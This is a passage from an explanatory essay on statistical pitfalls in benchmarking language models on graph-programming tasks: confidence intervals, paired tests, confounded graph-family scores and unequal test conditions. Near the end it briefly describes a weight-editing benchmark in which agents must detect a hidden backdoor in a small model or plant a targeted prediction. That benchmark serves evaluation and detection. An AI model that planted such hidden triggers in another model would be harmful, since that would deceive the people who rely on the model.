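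Another method is to resample by problem. The tester draws 40 problems at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the graphs for each. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the pass rates form a confidence interval. Drawing individual graphs instead would produce almost the same misleadingly small error as the simple formula. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

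Free software now does these calculations. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated answers to the same question and comparisons between models.

#### Small numbers of problems

Both methods work best with many problems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them on simulated results with known true scores. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formulas for large samples.) Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors and resampling also gave intervals that were too narrow with little data. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian method with an explicit model of the clusters was reliable at every size they tried. With 40 problems, a clustered standard error is therefore much better than the simple one but probably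 still somewhat too small.

If each problem is simply solved or not solved, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For a share $p$ of $n$ problems, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

GPT-3.5 at first solved none of Wu and colleagues' nine hard LeetCode problems. For that result, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would imply that the model could never solve such a problem. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 30%. GPT-4 solved three of the nine, and its Wilson interval runs from 12% to 65%.

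### Comparing two results on the same problems

Two models usually attempt the same problems, and both tend to find the same ones hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference between the models on each problem:

$$\text{Var}[A - B] = \text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[B] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, B]$$

The more the models agree about which problems are hard, the larger the last term and the smaller the error.

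Suppose two models attempt the same 40 problems. Both solve 22, only the first solves another 6, only the second solves another 2, and neither solves the remaining 10, so their scores are 70% and 60%. The standard error of the difference is 10.6 points if the tester ignores the fact that both models attempted the same problems, and 6.9 points if the tester accounts for it. Even with the smaller error, the 10-point lead could be due to chance.

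Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, a difference must reach 11 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging over many programs per problem lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points. With only 40 problems, these thresholds would roughly double. Wang also found that, in paired comparisons, randomness in the sampled programs usually adds more variation than the choice of problems, so a tester who can't add problems can still detect much smaller differences by sampling more programs for each one.

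### Does structured prompting help?

Wu and colleagues propose a prompting method called Structured Symbolic Decomposition. The prompt instructs a model to restate the problem, break it into smaller parts in symbolic form, choose an algorithm for each part and then write the program. It also includes test cases from the benchmark to help the model interpret the problem and check its code.

With this method, GPT-4 solved six of the nine hard LeetCode problems, compared with three with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Wu and colleagues don't say which ones, so GPT-4 may have gained three problems and lost none, or gained four and lost one, and so on.

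An exact paired test considers only the problems whose result changed. If the method made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance that three changes are all gains would then be $(1/2)^3 = 1/8$, and the chance that all three go the same way, in either direction, would be $1/4$. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this one-sided if the method has no effect, so even in the most favourable case it is 0.25, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four gains and one loss, it would be 0.38.

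Nine problems are too few to test the method properly. GPT-4 had already solved three, so it would have needed to solve all nine with the method for the improvement to be statistically significant ($p = 0.03$).

GPT-4o also solved three more problems with the method, and GPT-3.5 solved one more. If no model lost a problem, the three models together had seven gains and no losses. That would give $p = 0.016$ if the gains were independent, but they probably aren't, because all three models attempted the same nine problems, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have gained the same three.

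In the experiment with six problems, the average gain across four models was 17.4 points, ranging from 6.8 for GPT-4o to 29.3 for Gemini Pro. GPT-4 and GPT-4o passed every path-planning test with either prompt, so each could have improved on at most five problems. Even five gains and no losses would give $p = 0.06$. The large gains for Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet make it plausible that the method helps weaker models, but a convincing test would need many more problems.

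It would also have to separate the effect of the prompt's instructions from the effect of its test cases. In the shortest-cycle example, these cases include the six-node graph that exposes GPT-4o's error. A model given this graph and its correct answer has a good chance of avoiding the error whether or not it breaks the problem into parts.

### Significance tests on kinds of graph

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models do better on directed graphs than on undirected ones. They report p-values for eight models, five of them below 0.05. They don't name the test, but an ordinary two-sample t-test on their published scores reproduces all eight values. For each model, the test compares eight averages for directed graphs with eight for undirected graphs, one for each of the connected, disconnected, cyclic and acyclic versions of sparse and planar graphs.

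This test assumes that the eight averages on each side are independent, but all eight come from the same programs, at most 20 for directed problems and 20 for undirected ones. One wrong program can lower all eight averages. The test therefore measures how much scores vary between kinds of graph, but not how much they would vary with different problems or programs.

The last column of the table gives a rough p-value, treating each problem as one observation. It assumes that there are 20 problems on each side of the comparison and that each program passes either all of its graphs or none.

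| Model | Directed | Undirected | Published p-value | With problems as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.9% | 40.1% | 0.000003 | 0.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.1% | 52.1% | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 26.9% | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 43.4% | 35.1% | 0.022 | 0.6 |

None of the five differences is significant on this basis. A lower $\rho$ would reduce the p-values. Claude's p-value would fall below 0.05 if $\rho$ were less than about 0.7, which is possible, but the other four would do so only if $\rho$ were below 0.2. Both calculations also assume that the directed and undirected problems are equally hard, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may not be true.

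In another analysis, they compared eight models' scores on small-world graphs with the same models' scores on Erdős–Rényi and power-law graphs. The p-values were 0.83 and 0.76, and they concluded that the models handle the three families about equally well. But a high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and this test may have been unlikely to detect one. If it was unpaired again, it compared any difference between families with the spread between models, whose scores ranged from 29% to 99%. If all eight models had scored exactly 3 points lower on one family, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.8, while a paired test that counted how many models did worse would give 0.008.

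## What differences between graph categories mean

Benchmarks break their scores down by kind of graph and kind of problem. Graph categories include family (such as sparse or complete), size, and whether the graph has a cycle. Problems can be grouped by task, such as path finding or topological sorting, or by difficulty. GraphGym's comparison of classical and LeetCode tasks is also between kinds of problem.

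Each problem statement in GraphEval36K specifies whether its graphs' edges have directions. The benchmark has 20 directed problems and 20 different undirected ones, so no program runs on both directed and undirected graphs.

### What a score for a graph family measures

When a test gives the model each graph as text, a low score on dense graphs may mean that the model has trouble reading them. In GraphEval36K, the model finishes its program before any test graph appears, so a low score in one category shows which kind of graph the program fails on.

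Suppose a model writes a program to decide whether an undirected graph contains a cycle, and the program searches only from node 0. It is always right on connected graphs, but on the graph with edges 0–1, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–2 it misses the triangle because the search never leaves nodes 0 and 1. A table of results would show a weakness on disconnected graphs. The fault is a missing loop over starting nodes, which the model might include the next time it writes the program.

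Let $r_{p,f}$ be the share of graphs from family $f$ that the program for problem $p$ passes, and let $P_f$ be the set of problems that the tester runs on that family. With equal numbers of graphs per problem, the family's score is

$$R_f = \frac{1}{|P_f|}\sum_{p \in P_f} r_{p,f}.$$

Two families can have different scores because the programs behave differently on them or because the sets of problems differ.

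In GraphEval36K, the sets do differ. Wu and colleagues generated 100 graphs per sub-category, and sparse and planar graphs have four sub-categories each. A directed problem that ran on all eight would have at least 800 test cases, but the average is 670. An undirected problem that ran on every sub-category would have at least 1,600, but the average is 1,175. Some gaps are unavoidable. For example, the course problem has no valid input with a cycle.

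### GraphEval36K's scores by family

Wu and colleagues write that on dense and complete graphs the closed models "achieve passing rates close to 100%", while open models such as Mixtral score 70 to 80%. Their own table of results disagrees:

| Graphs | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, undirected | 94–99% | 85–87% | 61–68% | 73–77% |
| Dense, undirected | 81% | 75% | 60% | 46% |
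| Dense, directed | 48% | 48% | 38% | 39% |
| Complete, undirected | 64% | 86% | 33% | 57% |

The sentence fits GPT-4o and Mixtral on regular graphs, so Wu and colleagues may have read the wrong rows. No closed model comes close to 100% on dense or complete graphs.

The scores on directed dense graphs are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues set the density at 0.7, meaning that 70% of the $n(n-1)$ possible directed edges are present. A DAG can have at most $n(n-1)/2$ edges, a density of 0.5, so none of these graphs can be acyclic. The course problem therefore can't use them, and neither can the problem that allows each node at most one outgoing edge. Either fewer problems ran on these graphs or some of the inputs were invalid. The appendix lists only sparse and planar graphs for directed problems, so it doesn't show which happened. The ranking of the models is also odd. Llama 3 8B has the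 lowest average of all ten models on directed sparse and planar graphs, but on directed dense graphs it has the highest score, at 49%, and DeepSeek-V3 has the lowest, at 20%.

The low scores on complete graphs are puzzling for a different reason. For several of the problems that Wu and colleagues print, the answer on a complete graph depends only on the number of nodes, $n$:

- A path exists between any two nodes.
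- The shortest cycle has length 3.
- Adding at most two edges can make every degree even only if $n$ is odd, because there is no room for another edge.
- The maximal network rank, the largest number of roads that touch at least one of two cities, is $2n - 3$.

Complete graphs don't make these problems conceptually harder. GPT-4o's score of 64% and Claude's 33% may come from programs that list every path, which takes too long in a complete graph, or from a harder selection of problems. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

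Nor is there a consistent effect of cycles. The table shows pass rates on sparse graphs.

| Model | Directed, cyclic | Directed, acyclic | Undirected, cyclic | Undirected, acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 75% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 68% | 80% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 78% | 88% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73% | 84% | 79% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 79% | 97% | 89% |

For these five models, cycles go with lower scores on directed problems and higher scores on undirected ones, and planar graphs show the same reversal. If cycles simply confused the models, they should go with lower scores in both halves of the table. Topological sorting may partly explain the difference, because several models did well on it and it can raise scores only on directed acyclic graphs. It can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also did well on topological sorting but scored slightly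 lower on directed acyclic graphs than on directed cyclic ones.

### How harder problems make a family look hard

Suppose a model passes 90% of the test cases on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, whatever the family. The tester runs eight easy and two hard problems on sparse graphs, but two easy and eight hard problems on dense graphs. The scores are then

$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 30 = 42\%.$$

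The model appears to be 36 points worse on dense graphs, although density makes no difference at all.

The gap can even hide an advantage. Suppose the model's programs do 5 points better on dense graphs, for easy and hard problems alike:

| Family | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 90% (8 problems) | 30% (2 problems) | 78% |
| Dense | 95% (2 problems) | 35% (8 problems) | 47% |

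Dense graphs still look 31 points worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses or disappears within subgroups (as described in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, a 2025 benchmark of statistical reasoning). Giving easy and hard problems equal weight in both families removes the distortion, and the scores become 60% for sparse graphs and 65% for dense ones.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment with six sampled problems, the gap between graph categories may also come from which problems each category included. With the ordinary prompt, Claude scored 50% on small-world graphs and 66.67% on power-law graphs, and Gemini Pro scored 0% and 33.33%. These scores would result if the power-law category included three problems, the small-world category included only two of those, and both models solved the third. Claude would then have solved two of three problems on power-law graphs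 and one of two on small-world graphs, and Gemini Pro one of three and none of two. Alternatively, some programs may fail on small-world graphs. The number of problems behind each score would show which explanation is right, but Wu and colleagues don't report it.

### Two scores for path finding

A model's score on one category of problem can differ widely between experiments. On path finding, Claude 3 Sonnet passed 6.25% of the test cases in the main analysis but 85.24% in the six-problem experiment, before Wu and colleagues applied their prompting method.

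The choice of problems could produce such a jump. If Claude solved one path-finding problem and failed the rest, its score would be low on the full set and high on a sample that contained only the problem it solved. But the numbers make this explanation unlikely on its own. Suppose there are $k$ path-finding problems with equal numbers of graphs, one of them is in the sample, and Claude's program is the same in both analyses. That program alone would contribute $85.24/k$ points to the full score, so

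$$\frac{85.24}{k} \le 6.25 \quad \Rightarrow \quad k \ge 14.$$

GraphEval36K has only 40 problems for nine concepts, an average of about four each. Something else must have changed, unless path finding has far more problems than average or the sampled problem has unusually few graphs.

Claude may have written a different program the second time, perhaps because the prompt was different. The grader may have failed to run a correct program in the main analysis, since one missing import would fail every graph for that problem. Or one of the figures may be a misprint. Gemini Pro's pass rate instead fell from 21.94% to 0%. Selection easily explains this drop, because a sample can leave out every problem that a model solved.

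The concept labels also fit some problems poorly. Wu and colleagues use the same problem, finding the longest cycle in a directed graph, as their example of both path planning and calculations on DAGs, although a DAG has no cycles. If that problem counts towards both scores, one faulty program lowers both. Their example of "parent-child relations" is to assign the numbers 1 to $n$ to cities so that the roads between them have the largest possible total. A program can solve it by sorting the cities by degree, without using parent-child relations. A low score under one of these labels is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand that concept.

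### Directed and undirected problems

Wu and colleagues warn that their directed and undirected problems may differ in difficulty. Which set is easier varies by model. Averaged over sparse and planar graphs, Claude scored 26 points higher on directed problems and Qwen2.5-Coder 12 points higher, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 16 points higher on undirected ones. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two scores were within about a point of each other. A difference in difficulty that affected every model alike could not produce gaps in opposite directions. But each set has 20 problems, so one program that fails on every graph lowers the average for that set by about 5 points, and three or four such programs could account for DeepSeek-V3's gap.

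The gap between directed and undirected graphs depends heavily on which problems are selected. In the experiment with six problems, GPT-4 scored 51.25% on directed graphs and 89.87% on undirected ones. On the sparse and planar graphs of the full benchmark, the corresponding averages are 64.5% and 65.5%.

### The same problems on every family

The simplest remedy is to run the same programs on every family. Each program is then compared with itself, so the difficulty of the problems cancels out. The tester has to leave out problems that some families can't support, such as the course problem, so the conclusions apply only to the problems that remain.

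*CodeGraph* (2024), an early study of models that answer graph questions by writing code, used the same basic tasks on seven kinds of graph, with 500 graphs of each kind. On four tasks, including counting edges and checking whether a particular edge exists, scores for the best and worst kinds differed by less than 5.4 percentage points. These results are better evidence about the effect of graph structure than GraphEval36K's family scores, but only for very easy tasks.

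*GraphOmni* applies the same principle to text tests. It combines seven graph generators, seven ways of writing out a graph and nine kinds of prompt, and isolates each factor by averaging over all combinations of the others. GraphGym also uses the same tasks at every size, but because of the missing graphs, its results at 10,000 nodes are not matched with those at other sizes. Its comparison of explicit with implicit descriptions is safer, because both versions of a task use the same graphs.

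Even when the task is the same, the graph family can determine the right answer. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) tested Google's PaLM 62B on whether a graph described in text contains a cycle. With one kind of prompt, the model was right on 91.7% of complete graphs but only 5.9% of path graphs, in which the nodes form a single line. Complete graphs of three or more nodes always contain a cycle, and path graphs never do. A model that answered "yes" about 93% of the time, regardless of the graph, would get nearly the same scores.

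With the same prompt, PaLM scored only 19.8% when asked whether two nodes in a complete graph share an edge. The answer is always "yes", so the model must have answered "no" or given no usable answer most of the time. It makes little sense to call the model good or bad at complete graphs, since its score depended on whether its usual answer happened to be right.

*GraphOmni* reports the score of random guessing for each task, which is about 66 to 71% for connectivity. A tester could also calculate such a baseline for each graph family, because one fixed answer can be right for every graph in a family. For example, two of *GraphOmni*'s generators produce bipartite graphs, whose nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups, and another produces forests, which have no cycles. Neither kind can contain a triangle, so a model that always answered zero would get every triangle-counting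 question on these graphs right.

A statistical correction is also possible. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. They estimated how much a tendency to do better on questions with particular correct answers contributed to each model's score, separately from the model's other strengths and weaknesses. Programs can have similar biases. For example, a program that always returns "true" will score highly on any family where "true" is usually correct.

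### Matched problems

No program can run on both the directed and the undirected problems in GraphEval36K, so a fair comparison would need matched pairs of problems whose programs differ only where direction matters. A tester could write one pair that asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another, first with one-way roads and then with two-way roads. Another pair could ask whether a graph contains a cycle. The arrows 0→1 and 1→0 form a cycle in a directed graph, but in an undirected graph, a program that goes from node 0 to node 1 must not count going back along the same edge as a cycle.

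Comparisons between languages have the same problem. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on English and Indian-language questions from two different benchmarks, and the models got 62% of the English questions right but only 48% of the others. The paper presents these figures as descriptions of the two benchmarks, compares questions of similar difficulty, and doesn't attribute the gap to language alone. It says that isolating the effect of language would take a matched, translated benchmark. Wu and colleagues' scores for direction should be treated the same way.

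Even with matching, a change of graph category may not affect every problem in the same way. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), an average of 48.3% of the translated MGSM mathematics questions tested were significantly easier or harder than their English versions, after allowing for the models' overall ability in each language. The same could happen with graph families. Dense graphs might expose a slow program for one problem and make another problem trivial, so a tester should publish the difference for each problem as well as the average.

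When exact pairs don't exist, a tester can balance the categories by difficulty. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) uses 315 problems, 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty levels based on Codeforces ratings. The hardest level covers ratings from 1901 to 3500, so the hard problems of one type could still be much harder than those of another.

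Human ratings are also an imperfect guide to what models find hard. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics questions and their difficulty for models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. LeetCode's labels were a better guide in a small test by Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 solved all eight easy and medium problems but only three of the nine hard ones. Such labels can prevent large mismatches in difficulty, but smaller ones can easily remain.

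### Estimating the difficulty of each problem

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. In a common version, the chance that model $i$ solves problem $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the problem's difficulty. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, $b_j$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model of ability 1 solves a problem of difficulty 0 with probability 73% and one of difficulty 2 with probability 27%, so a large gap in pass rates needn't mean any gap in ability.

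*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each model a separate ability in each category, $\theta_{it}$ for category $t$. If we treat directed and undirected problems as categories that share no problems, adding 1 to every model's ability in one category and to the difficulty of every problem in it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the results whether undirected problems are harder or all the models are worse at them. We can still tell that Claude is weaker on undirected problems relative to DeepSeek-V3, because both models attempted the same ones.

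An outside measure of difficulty can fix the scale. *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses Codeforces ratings, which come from human contestants. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with rating $r$ solves a problem with rating $d$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-r)/400}}.$$

A model rated 1600 should solve 91% of problems rated 1200 and 9% of those rated 2000. If it did much worse than predicted only on undirected-graph problems, that would suggest a real weakness, provided the ratings reflect how hard the problems are for models.

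For graph families, the problems themselves can link the categories, since many GraphEval36K programs ran on several families. A mixed-effects model can use this overlap. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of search systems, uses one to separate the factors it studies from the difficulty of each dataset. Adapted to graphs, it would be

$$y_{ipf} = \beta_0 + \beta_i + \beta_f + \beta_{if} + u_p + \varepsilon_{ipf},$$

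where $y_{ipf}$ is model $i$'s pass rate on problem $p$ and family $f$. The term $u_p$ captures the difficulty of the problem, $\beta_f$ the effect of the family on all models, and $\beta_{if}$ any extra effect on one model. Anyone with the pass rates for each problem could fit this to GraphEval36K, though 40 problems would leave wide margins of error.

### Node, edge and graph level in GABench

Tan and colleagues divide two of GABench's categories, retrieval and graph theory, into three levels. A node-level task might be to find a node's degree, an edge-level task to find the shortest path between two nodes, and a graph-level task to find the graph's diameter. The table gives success rates averaged over six models and three types of dataset.

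| Category | Node level | Edge level | Graph level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 34.79% | 33.05% | 24.54% |
| Graph theory | 35.79% | 23.99% | 26.77% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that graph-level tasks are the hardest in retrieval, and suggest that extracting subgraphs and combining statistics gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. In graph theory, they find that edge-level tasks are the hardest, and suggest that agents choose the wrong pairs of nodes or misread paths. Both explanations are plausible, but the levels use different questions and tools, so a few awkward tools could lower the score of a whole level.

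Models also differ widely in ways the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model overall, scored 44% on node-level retrieval, 69% on edge-level and 57% on graph-level, so it did worst on the level that is easiest on average.

The finding about edge-level graph theory may depend on a misprint. Gemini 3 Flash has nine pairs of scores for retrieval and graph theory. Five pairs match to two decimal places, and two more differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, which is very unlikely for different tasks. One of the remaining pairs is 62.50% for retrieval and 6.25% for graph theory, both on edge-level tasks about molecules. If 6.25 should be 62.50, the edge-level average for graph theory rises from 23.99% to 27.1%, just above the graph-level average. Leaving out Gemini's scores, in case they are all unreliable, gives 28.0% for edge level and 29.9% for graph level, a very small gap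 for five models.

GABench's graph types aren't matched either. Success rates over all tasks averaged 29.43% on graphs whose nodes carry text, 25.42% on molecules and 17.28% on graphs whose nodes carry numbers. Tan and colleagues suggest that text may help agents to identify nodes and interpret results. But the three types come from different datasets. The molecules have about 26 nodes each, while the largest graph with numerical attributes has 3.7 million, and the subjects range from citations to bank credit. A better test would ask the same questions about one network twice, once with text attached to its nodes and once with the text replaced by numbers.

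## Comparing closed and open-weight models

Users can run an open-weight model on private hardware, inspect it and retrain it. The usual argument for paying for a closed model is that it is more capable. Graph-coding tests have produced different estimates of how much more capable, partly because they compared models under different conditions.

### GraphEval36K and ProGraph

Wu and colleagues tested five models of each kind on GraphEval36K and concluded that closed models lead but that the gap is narrowing. They write that "private models consistently outperform open-source models in all graph categories". Their own results on sparse and planar graphs contradict this, as these averages show:

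| Models | Directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|
| All five closed models | 62% | 53% |
| All five open-weight models | 62% | 59% |
| Best closed model (GPT-4o) | 72% | 73% |
| Best open-weight model | 78% (Qwen2.5-Coder) | 88% (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Open-weight models without Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 47% |

Closed models still led on some other graph families. GPT-4o passed 99% of the tests on small-world, Erdős–Rényi and power-law graphs, compared with 93% for DeepSeek-V3. On complete graphs, GPT-4 passed 86% and DeepSeek-V3 passed 68%.

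The last row of the table shows that two models closed the gap. Both came out in the final months of 2024 and GPT-4o came out in May, so half a year of general progress could explain much of the change. There were also only 20 undirected problems, so DeepSeek-V3's 14-point lead over GPT-4o amounts to about three programs.

Li and colleagues compared models of very different sizes on ProGraph, the benchmark built on six Python libraries. The closed models were 18 to 36% accurate. The two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, scored 12% and 24%, but they had only 8 and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek Coder still did slightly better than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about today's models, but they show how easily a difference in size can be mistaken for a difference between open and closed models.

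Li and colleagues then trained the two small models on 29,260 questions and answers about the same six libraries, which raised their accuracy to between 45% and 47%. The best closed model reached 46% when it could look up the libraries' documentation. Open weights have an advantage here, since anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the model for a particular job. But the similar scores don't show that the small models had become as capable in general. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training questions and reworded the test questions, so the two sets probably resemble each other. GCoder, another model retrained for graph programming, also did worse than an ordinary Llama model on GraphGym's unfamiliar tasks.

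### One closed model in GraphGym

GraphGym includes only one closed model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The table compares it with four of the strongest open-weight models. The third row shows results under the stricter grading, in which the program also has to reconstruct the graph from the prompt.

| Setting | o4-mini | Nemotron 3 Super | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
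| Code, graph in a file | 74.1% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| Code, graph in the prompt | 57.3% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 36.0% |
| The same, whole program graded | 32.0% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 38.5% | 37.8% |
| Text | 48.9% | 29.2% | 35.1% | 44.5% | 47.4% |

With the graph in a file, which is the better test of algorithmic skill, the five models are practically level. The 1.4 points between first and last are well within what chance could produce on 202 tasks. With the graph in the prompt, o4-mini leads by 9.3 points, and under the stricter grading DeepSeek-V3.2 overtakes it. (The stricter scores probably leave out some runs, so they are less reliable than the others.)

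o4-mini's lead in the second row depends on graph size. On 10-node graphs it scored 89.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.5%. On 1,000-node graphs it scored 43.1%, and the next best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 26.2%. One likely reason is that o4-mini more often skipped copying the graph into its program, since it reconstructed the graph correctly in only 53.1% of cases, against 88.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Skipping the copy shortens the reply and doesn't lower the score when the grader supplies the graph, but it fails when the grader runs the whole program. If this explanation is right, the closed model's advantage here would come from leaving out the graph under a form of grading that allowed it, rather than from better algorithms.

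o4-mini is also a poor stand-in for closed models in general. OpenAI released it in April 2025 as the smaller companion to o3, and three of its four rivals in the table are newer. The near tie shows that several open-weight models had caught up with a small closed model about a year old. It leaves open how they compare with the best closed models of 2026.

DeepSeek-V3 was used in building GraphGym, which might favour other DeepSeek models. But Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma did as well as the DeepSeek models when the graph was in a file, so any such advantage is unlikely to explain the tie.

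#### Unequal numbers of runs

GraphGym's published scores imply that the models did not all complete the same runs. The strict score $S$, the lenient score $L$ and the number of failures $E$ together determine the total number of runs:

$$N = \frac{E}{1 - S/L}$$

For o4-mini on 10,000-node graphs stored in files, this gives $168 / (1 - 49.5/84.7) \approx 404$, the planned number. For Nemotron, it gives $152 / (1 - 51.5/87.9) \approx 367$. The figures for 100 and 1,000 nodes give nearly the same totals for each model, so rounding can't be the cause.

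The last two columns of the table show how far the overall score would move if all the missing runs had failed or all had passed.

| Model | Runs per graph size | Published score | If the missing runs failed | If they passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 404 | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 401 | 74.8% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | about 402 | 74.3% | 73.9% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 374 | 75.3% | 69.7% | 77.1% |
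| Nemotron 3 Super | about 367 | 75.5% | 68.6% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 306 | 73.4% | 55.6% | 79.9% |

Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1, the two models with the highest published scores, could each be several points below o4-mini. The tie still holds because DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma have almost complete results.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the missing runs, but the token limit may be the cause. The five models with the fewest runs are Nemotron, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and its two smaller offshoots, all of which reason at length before they answer. On prompts with 10-node graphs, only these five have any failed runs, between 9 and 58 each. These prompts are short, so the models were most likely still reasoning when they reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. If some runs like these are missing from the results, the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

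### What has to be equal

It is tempting to make a comparison fair by giving every model identical settings, but identical settings can favour one side.

#### Size and price

Makers of closed models rarely publish how large the models are, so testers usually compare prices. In *FindStatBench* (2026), a test of writing programs for combinatorics, the best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 56.0% of individual cases right, and the best open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, got 55.1%. The full test cost $22 with Claude and $2.83 with gpt-oss. Size is only a rough guide to ability, even within one family. The general-purpose Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters beat the specialized coding version, which has 480 billion, by 6.5 points.

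GraphGym allows every model one reply despite the difference in price. For the price of one attempt from Claude, a user could buy nearly eight from gpt-oss. As with pass@k, the extra attempts help only a user who can recognize a correct program.

#### Reasoning effort, output limits and context windows

Many current models can spend more or fewer tokens on reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues used each model's default setting, which reflects its maker's own balance of cost and quality. Under the usual limit of 8,192 tokens, a model that spends 7,000 on reasoning has about 1,200 left for its program. *FindStatBench* found that gpt-oss models had failures linked to their reasoning budget. Testing each model at several token limits would show whether a low score comes from poor programs or unfinished ones.

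Context windows also differ widely among open-weight models. In GraphGym, Gemma and Nemotron can take 262,144 tokens, but Qwen2.5-72B can take only 32,768. Even a sparse graph of 10,000 nodes is far too long to fit in Qwen2.5-72B's context window, so its program would have to read the graph from a file.

#### Software around the model

When a model works as an agent, other software runs its commands, returns the results and decides how much of the conversation to keep. In GABench, Tan and colleagues measured the effect of this software by running one model, GLM-5-turbo, in three such systems. Its average success rate on machine-learning tasks with graphs was 34.9% in OpenClaw, 60.2% in Hermes and 87.8% in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. The ranking depended on the type of task. Hermes beat OpenClaw on four of the five types, but on classifying molecules it scored 7%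 and OpenClaw 27%.

These differences are far larger than the gap between the two best models in GABench. In OpenClaw, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 37.7% of all tasks and the closed GPT-5 mini on 34.5%. Another system might well reverse that order. The grading is a further reason for doubt, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from the same company as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the answers. The closed models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were also the smaller and cheaper kind.

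#### Hosting

The maker of a closed model, or an approved partner, usually hosts it, but any company can host an open-weight model, and hosts may run it differently. Some save memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at four. The lower precision can change the program a model writes, as can the smaller rounding differences that Yuan and colleagues studied.

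Wang and colleagues accessed their models through OpenAI, DeepSeek and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. Their description of the setup doesn't give the host or number format for each model, so a score for "Llama 3.3 70B" applies to whichever version the host was running.

### An example of unequal conditions

*How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (Moreira and Lumburovska, 2026) reported one of the widest gaps between closed and open-weight models. It tests weight-space programming, in which a language model inspects and changes another neural network's parameters directly, without the usual training methods. The 152 tasks use small language models. In one, the agent must find which of two nearly identical models contains a hidden backdoor. In another, it must make a model predict "violin" after "ladder" without changing anything else. A score of 0 means no improvement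 on a simple baseline, and 100 is a perfect result.

| Model | Access | Score | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 51.0 | $0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 37.6 | $4.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | 33.7 | $1.89 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Closed | 29.0 | $0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | 8.9 | $0.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | 7.5 | $0.83 |
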